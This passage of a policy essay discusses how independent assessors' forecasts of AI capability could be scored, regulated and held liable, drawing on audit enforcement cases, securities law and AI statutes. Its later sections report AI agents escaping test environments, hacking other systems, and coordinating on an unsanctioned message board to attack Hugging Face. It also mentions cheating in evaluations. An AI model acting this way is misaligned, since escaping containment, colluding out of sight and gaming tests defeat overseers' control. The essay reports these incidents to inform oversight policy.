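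Testing every three months would bring the first results sooner. A model that reaches six hours has also reached three, so a reviewer can't count the four answers about Heron as if they were about four separate models. An assessor who is good at forecasting ordinary growth may still be bad at judging the chance of an extreme jump, and frequent questions test the first skill much better than the second.

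### What a scoring scheme needs

The assessor has to define the outcome before the period begins, including the test set, the success rate and how to treat cheating. Cheating made METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol hard to interpret. The tests also need tasks well above the threshold. Otherwise they may become too easy for models within the year, as AISI's older hacking tasks did, and nobody could check the opinion against the outcome.

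At the end of the period, somebody has to retest the same weights with the best methods then known, within the attackers' budget stated in the opinion. Reports of what users have achieved aren't enough, because the most successful attackers may keep quiet. The tester should be independent of both the assessor and the developer, since both look better if the retest finds little. Some of the tasks should also be secret.

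Rerunning the test with the original scaffold and budget would help explain a bad forecast. If the rerun also scores much higher than the original result, the assessor made a mistake in the original test or had bad luck. If only newer methods raise the score, the tester can check whether those methods were already public when the assessor signed. This would separate capability the assessor missed from capability added later, which most published results don't do.

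These checks require the developer to keep the weights available, which is far from certain given the model retirements that Facchini encountered. Developers can stop selling a model and still store it for testers, so the opinion should make continued storage a condition.

A public register should record each opinion before the model's release. Otherwise, an assessor could later advertise the forecasts that came true and leave out the rest. The Mexx case suggests that the register should also include unfinished assessments. It could list each one when work starts, with the assessor's name, so that everyone would see if a developer changed assessors after an unwelcome draft. The register could keep details that would help attackers sealed until a fixed date.

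Some opinions will lose their basis during the year, for example because the developer trains the model further. The register should keep those too. Otherwise a developer could remove an opinion from the record by making a small change to a model that was about to cross its threshold. The tester can still run the original weights to check whether the forecast was sound.

### Default studies as a precedent

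Credit rating agencies have long kept a record like this. They grade companies and governments, from AAA downwards, by how likely they are to repay their debts. Every year the large agencies publish *default studies*, which compare past grades with actual defaults. Moody's data on companies go back to 1920, and S&P's to 1981.

To check its ratings, a credit rating agency takes every company that had a rating on January 1, groups the companies by grade, and counts how many in each group default over the next year, the next five years and so on. It repeats this for each year. Because it counts every rated company from the start, the agency can't later leave out the ratings that turned out to be wrong. If the grades work, B-rated companies should default more often than BB-rated ones, and BB-rated ones more often than BBB-rated ones.

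A register of AI opinions could use the same format. Each January, a reviewer would group all models with a current opinion by their stated risk (perhaps below 5%, from 5% to 10%, and from 10% to 50%) and publish how many in each group crossed their thresholds. Readers could check whether groups with higher stated risk crossed more often, long before there was enough evidence to check the exact percentages.

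The agencies also usually count a *distressed exchange* as a failure. In such a deal, a company avoids bankruptcy by getting its lenders to accept less than it owes them. The audit studies count only bankruptcies or liquidations, so if an auditor had warned about a company that survived this way, the warning would count as false. AI assessors could likewise count partial results, such as a model that completes most of a long attack but needs human help with one step.

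Even credit rating agencies have trouble checking their top ratings, because AAA-rated companies hardly ever default within a year. The agencies need decades of data on large numbers of companies, and AI assessors won't have that long a record or that many cases for some time.

A long record can also give false confidence about something new. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had decades of results for company bonds, but they gave the same top grades to complicated securities built from home loans. Most of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Similarly, a good record on hacking risks would be weak support for an assessor's opinion on biological risks, as would a record on closed models for an opinion on an open-weight one. The yearly figures should therefore keep these groups separate, even though that makes each sample smaller.

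## Who answers for an opinion that proves wrong

A scoring scheme can show that an assessor's forecasts are poor, but someone still has to decide whether to penalize the assessor for a bad one. Audit regulators have settled on holding the person who signs an opinion responsible for careless or dishonest work, but not for every prediction that turns out wrong. Without that rule, few people would sign a statement about the future, since an event correctly judged to have a 5% chance still happens one time in twenty.

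### The fine over Made.com

The collapse of the online furniture shop Made.com shows how the rule works. Its auditor, EY, signed a clean report on March 8, 2022, and found no material uncertainty for the period to June 2023. The company collapsed eight months later. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, fined EY £1.197 million, about three times the audit fee (FRC, *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Ms Julie Carlyle*, 2026).

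The FRC fined EY for the way its staff had tested the company's forecast. It does not suggest that EY should have warned of a material uncertainty. In its *Final Settlement Decision Notice* (2026), it accepts that the scale of the inflation and the fall in consumer spending may not have been reasonably foreseeable in March.

EY built a stress test in which sales fell by 30% and cash ran out in April 2023. It judged such a fall a remote possibility and accepted management's conclusion. But in EY's model, cash ran out in the same month if sales fell by 50%, stayed level or rose by 32%, so the chance of a fall in sales had no bearing on the result.

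An AI evaluator could make the same mistake. Suppose the evaluator gives the fictional Heron 1 ten times as many tokens, sees no improvement and concludes that extra compute doesn't help. If the scaffold stops every run after 50 steps, the model may never have used the extra tokens.

EY also gave too little weight to evidence that arrived before it signed. The company's forecast assumed that the market would grow by 10%, but board minutes from February recorded that it was shrinking. At the end of January, the company had £15 million less cash than the forecast implied. EY did not make that comparison because it used a different budget. EY also stated in its report that staff had checked the arithmetic of the forecast, a spreadsheet with 144 linked worksheets, but the tests described in its papers were of an earlier forecast model. An AI assessor who receives a new variant of a model shortly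 before release, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, would have to consider whether the old results still hold.

### Carillion and Thomas Cook

Carillion, a construction and services group with many public contracts, went into liquidation in January 2018, ten months after KPMG had signed a clean audit report. The regulator, the FRC, called KPMG's going-concern work for 2016 "seriously deficient" in *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023). KPMG had not responded to signs that Carillion was losing money in its main business and relying on short-term measures for cash.

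Carillion got some of its cash from an arrangement in which banks paid its suppliers early and Carillion repaid the banks later. Invoices under the arrangement reached £472 million at the end of 2016. According to the FRC's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1*, Carillion's accounts did not disclose the scale of the arrangement or its effect as a form of borrowing, and KPMG did minimal work on it.

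Some of the conduct went beyond carelessness. KPMG's staff finished parts of the audit more than six weeks after the date of the report, but recorded the work as if they had done it earlier. The partner in charge, Peter Meehan, sometimes told staff to record that he had reviewed papers without making sure that he had. The FRC found that he had failed to act with integrity. *Big 4 firm fined £14m for Carillion audit failings* reports that, in a separate case, KPMG was fined for giving the regulator false and misleading information about its audits of Carillion and another company. Fountain Court Chambers, whose barristers acted for the FRC, says that fine was £20 million, discounted to £14.4 million.

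EY did not challenge Thomas Cook's management enough about how the travel company, which collapsed in 2019, would cope with worse trading. It also did too little to test whether the company had enough cash and could keep its financial promises to lenders. The FRC concluded in its *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Richard Wilson* (2025) that EY was therefore not in a position to decide whether a material uncertainty existed. The FRC did not claim that the going concern basis was wrong, or that the breaches were dishonest or reckless.

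| | Carillion | Thomas Cook | Made.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | KPMG | EY | EY |
| End of the last year in the case | December 2016 | September 2018 | December 2021 |
| Fine for the firm | £26.5 million, cut to £18.55 million | £6.5 million, cut to £4.875 million | £1.8 million, cut to £1.197 million |
| Fine for the partner | £500,000, cut to £350,000 | £140,000, cut to £105,000 | £70,000, cut to £49,000 |
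| Other penalties | Partner excluded from his professional body for ten years | EY has to review a selection of its other audits | Severe reprimands |
| Date of the penalty | October 2023 | April 2025 | July 2026 |

(The discounts mostly reward cooperation and admissions. The fines also cover faults outside the going-concern work, and the Carillion column leaves out a smaller fine for the 2013 audit.)

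An investigation does not always end in a penalty. The FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2023* (2023) lists going concern among the recurring themes of its audit investigations and reports that the FRC closed seven cases of all kinds without further action. The auditors in the table had all audited companies that failed. An equally careless audit of a company that survived would probably have attracted less attention, so when a regulator waits for failures, whether it punishes a careless auditor depends partly on luck.

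Auditors can also face claims from people who lost money. Carillion's liquidators sued KPMG for £1.3 billion, alleging that it had missed warning signs. KPMG considered the claim without merit, and the two sides settled on confidential terms, according to Construction Enquirer's *KPMG settles with Carillion liquidator over £1.3bn legal battle* (2023).

Managers remain responsible for their own statements. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial markets, fined Carillion's former chief executive £237,700 in a *Final Notice* (2026). In separate notices, it fined two former finance directors, Richard Adam and Zafar Khan, £232,800 and £138,900 respectively.

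### When an opinion misleads

A leading U.S. case on liability for opinions is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought its shares also sued, under a law on the documents that companies file before they sell securities. That law does not require investors to prove that a company meant to deceive them.

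The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable in three situations:

- It does not hold the opinion it states.
- The opinion contains a false fact, such as "we believe our televisions are the sharpest because we use a patented technology" when there is no such patent.
- It leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

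A company that believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer may mislead investors by stating only the belief. But a company does not have to mention every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer objected, the company could leave out the objection, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right.

Suppose the assessor gives Heron 1 a 5% chance of reaching the eight-hour threshold, and Heron 1 reaches it. On the Court's reasoning, the opinion was not false if the assessor believed the figure. It could still have been misleading if the assessor skipped the long runs that readers would expect, or left out an early result close to eight hours.

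The Court also observed that a specific opinion suggests a more detailed investigation than a vague one. A probability of 17% therefore implies more work than the word "unlikely". Assessors who give numbers take on some legal risk, but they can reduce it by explaining how much of the figure rests on judgment.

Omnicare argued that liability would make companies stop sharing opinions. The Court saw no sign of this, partly because sellers have strong commercial reasons to talk about what they sell. This reasoning is less convincing for AI risk. A developer gains customers by describing how well its model writes software, but it has little commercial reason to volunteer an estimate that the model has a 25% chance of becoming dangerous.

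### The safe harbour for forecasts

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Congress created one for companies' forecasts in 1995, and its text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. In private lawsuits under the main law on securities trading, it protects a forward-looking statement if any of these applies:

- The company labels it as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the result different.
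- The statement is not important enough to matter to investors.
- The person suing cannot prove that whoever made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

The safe harbour is more generous than the rule for auditors, because it can protect a careless forecast as long as nobody knew it was false. Read literally, the first condition even protects a forecast known to be false if the warnings are good enough. The safe harbour also creates no duty to update a forecast. That would be a serious weakness in an AI opinion, because a new scaffold could make the opinion outdated within months.

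The protection extends to outside reviewers whom a company hires to speak on its behalf, which could include AI assessors. But it mainly covers statements about revenue, business plans and economic performance, so a forecast of the longest hacking task a model can complete does not clearly qualify. The Securities and Exchange Commission could add other kinds of forecast by rule.

Congress also excluded financial statements that follow US accounting rules, so the safe harbour does not protect a company's own going-concern note. It also does not cover initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, or tender offers, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares from existing shareholders. If an AI company forecast its models' capability in the filing for its first share sale, it could not rely on this protection.

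### Which AI laws would reach a mistaken forecast

California's SB 53 prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely believed a forecast but had done almost no testing would meet the good-faith requirement but probably fail the reasonableness requirement.

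Lawmakers added the exception while debating the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That limit applies to each violation, so a developer could pay less for a single prohibited statement than EY paid over one audit of a furniture shop.

The law covers only very large harms. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A wrong forecast about smaller attacks would fall outside that definition.

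New York's RAISE Act contains a similar ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations. If a New York court followed the reasoning in *Omnicare*, a sincere forecast with an honest account of its basis would not be false just because the model improved faster than expected.

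The final version of the RAISE Act does not require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Such an audit may not produce a forecast. An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework will consider future capability only if the framework covers it.

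The EU punishes poor risk management as well as false statements. The Next Web explained in August 2026 that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A careful forecast that proved wrong would not in itself break the rules. But a developer could have failed to assess and reduce the risk if it made no serious attempt to consider later improvements, or ignored them once they appeared.

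| Law | Careful forecast that proves wrong | Careless forecast | Forecast the developer does not believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Exempt | Prohibited if materially false or misleading | Prohibited if materially false or misleading |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably allowed | Prohibited if materially false or misleading | Prohibited if materially false or misleading |
| EU AI Act | Not a breach in itself | May show that the developer managed risk badly | Strong evidence that the developer managed risk badly |

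These penalties apply to developers. An independent assessor who signed a careless opinion would mainly face claims for breach of contract or ordinary negligence, and damage to their reputation. A developer that repeated the opinion in its own documents could still be liable for misleading readers, especially if it knew the opinion was flawed.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a company could avoid a fine even if it made a very poor forecast of what its model might do during testing.

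### What a developer could have foreseen

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The attack happened during a test inside the company, so the case is not directly about forecasts for released models. But a court may have to decide what OpenAI should have expected before July. Similar evidence would matter in a dispute over an opinion: earlier test results, warnings from staff, incidents at other companies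 and published research.

Whether an event counts as foreseeable could depend largely on how broadly the court describes it. It is easier to foresee that a capable hacking agent might get out of a test than that hundreds of agents would coordinate on a message board. Similarly, Heron 1's developer could easily foresee that somebody would write a better scaffold, even though it could hardly predict the exact one that would take the model past the threshold.

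A low probability would not necessarily excuse a developer. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose Heron has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold, and crossing it would create a 10% chance of a serious attack that causes $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is 0.05 × 0.10 × $1 billion, or $5 million, so a $2 million safeguard that would prevent the attack looks well worth the cost.

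A written opinion could become evidence against the developer that asked for it. Some developers may prefer not to ask for one, so that no document shows what they knew. A legal duty to obtain an opinion would remove that option. Courts could also treat a failure to ask as carelessness.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The FRC found that Carillion was a very important client for KPMG and for leading members of the audit team, and that this put their objectivity at risk. At Thomas Cook, EY let a restructuring partner with close business ties to the finance chief join the 2018 audit. That partner's team did much of the work on the going-concern conclusion, according to The Irish Times' *EY fined £4.9m in UK over Thomas Cook audits before 2019 collapse* (2025).

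AI assessors may depend on their clients even more. The few large developers control access to the unreleased models that assessors need. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence when outsiders test a model, what they examine and what they publish. An assessor who expects to need access again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer pays them nothing.

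They recommend that assessors disclose financial ties, and that people wait for a period before moving between a developer and an assessor. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable opinion. They also want funders to explore ways to pay for audits so that assessors depend less on the companies they judge. For example, a public body could charge every large developer a fee and assign the assessors itself. New York already plans to charge large developers for the running costs of its AI office, so it could build on that fee. Assigned assessors would still need enough expertise, and the public body could come under political pressure.

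Insurers have a different interest because they pay when things go wrong. They have reason to want accurate opinions, since an insurer that underestimates the risk loses money on claims, while one that exaggerates it loses customers to cheaper rivals. But policies limit payouts, so an insurer that can lose at most $100 million has little financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. Insurers can also exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' pending requests for such exclusions, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

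### Warnings for self-protection

Liability that is too strict would encourage assessors to warn about everything. Suppose a warning costs an assessor $500,000 because the developer takes its business elsewhere. If the assessor gives a clean opinion and the model crosses the threshold, a successful lawsuit costs $20 million. With p as the chance of a crossing and e as the chance that the assessor has to pay after one, an assessor who considers only money will warn when

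p × e × $20 million > $500,000

If assessors had to pay after every crossing, e would be 1 and they would warn whenever the chance exceeded 2.5%, so Heron would get a warning even at 5%. If careful assessors had to pay only when a court wrongly found them careless (perhaps after one crossing in ten), the cutoff would rise to 25%. They would then have a financial reason not to warn about the version of Heron with a 17% chance, even though the example scale calls for a warning above 10%.

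Requiring sincerity helps with this second problem. An assessor who believes the chance is 17% and reports 5% has not acted in good faith and should lose the protection. The assessor's working papers would be important evidence, as they were in the audit cases, so a rule that protects assessors should require them to keep complete records.

### Whether to protect assessors who act in good faith

Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for AI auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. Many organisations that evaluate AI models are small nonprofits, and a claim a hundredth the size of the one against KPMG could force one to close. The main argument for safe harbours is that, without some protection, these organisations may refuse to give probabilities, or may add so many conditions to their reports that nobody can use them.

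Others doubt that the threat of penalties does much harm. In comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader points out that developers already have reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Commenters disagree in the replies about whether a penalty would make developers much more reluctant, and one expects the ban to do more good than harm if the law also requires developers to publish enough detail. The same could apply to forecasts, since a developer that must publish one cannot avoid liability by saying nothing.

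The stronger objection is that protection could leave victims with nobody to sue. A developer might blame the assessor for a wrong opinion, while the assessor relied on the safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid this. The simplest way would be to protect only the assessor, so that buying an opinion never reduces the developer's responsibility for harm.

There is also no established best practice for forecasting a model's capability. In the Made.com case, the FRC could compare EY's work with numbered paragraphs of the going-concern standard. An AI assessor who skipped heavy elicitation or ignored a recent scaffold could argue that no rule required them to use either. Until a standard exists, "good faith" would protect much poor work.

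Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to set and enforce such standards, modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an assessor's accreditation. It would have to work much faster than the FRC, which took between four and seven years to impose the penalties in the table. An AI opinion covers about one year, and an assessor could sign dozens more before such a slow case ended.

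The new body should also inspect a random sample of opinions, including those on models that stayed below their thresholds. It could then catch a broken stress test before anything went wrong, and it would have examples of careful work to compare with a failed forecast. A safe harbour would be easier to justify once these inspections begin. Until then, a cap on damages for careful assessors would keep small organisations in business without removing their liability entirely.
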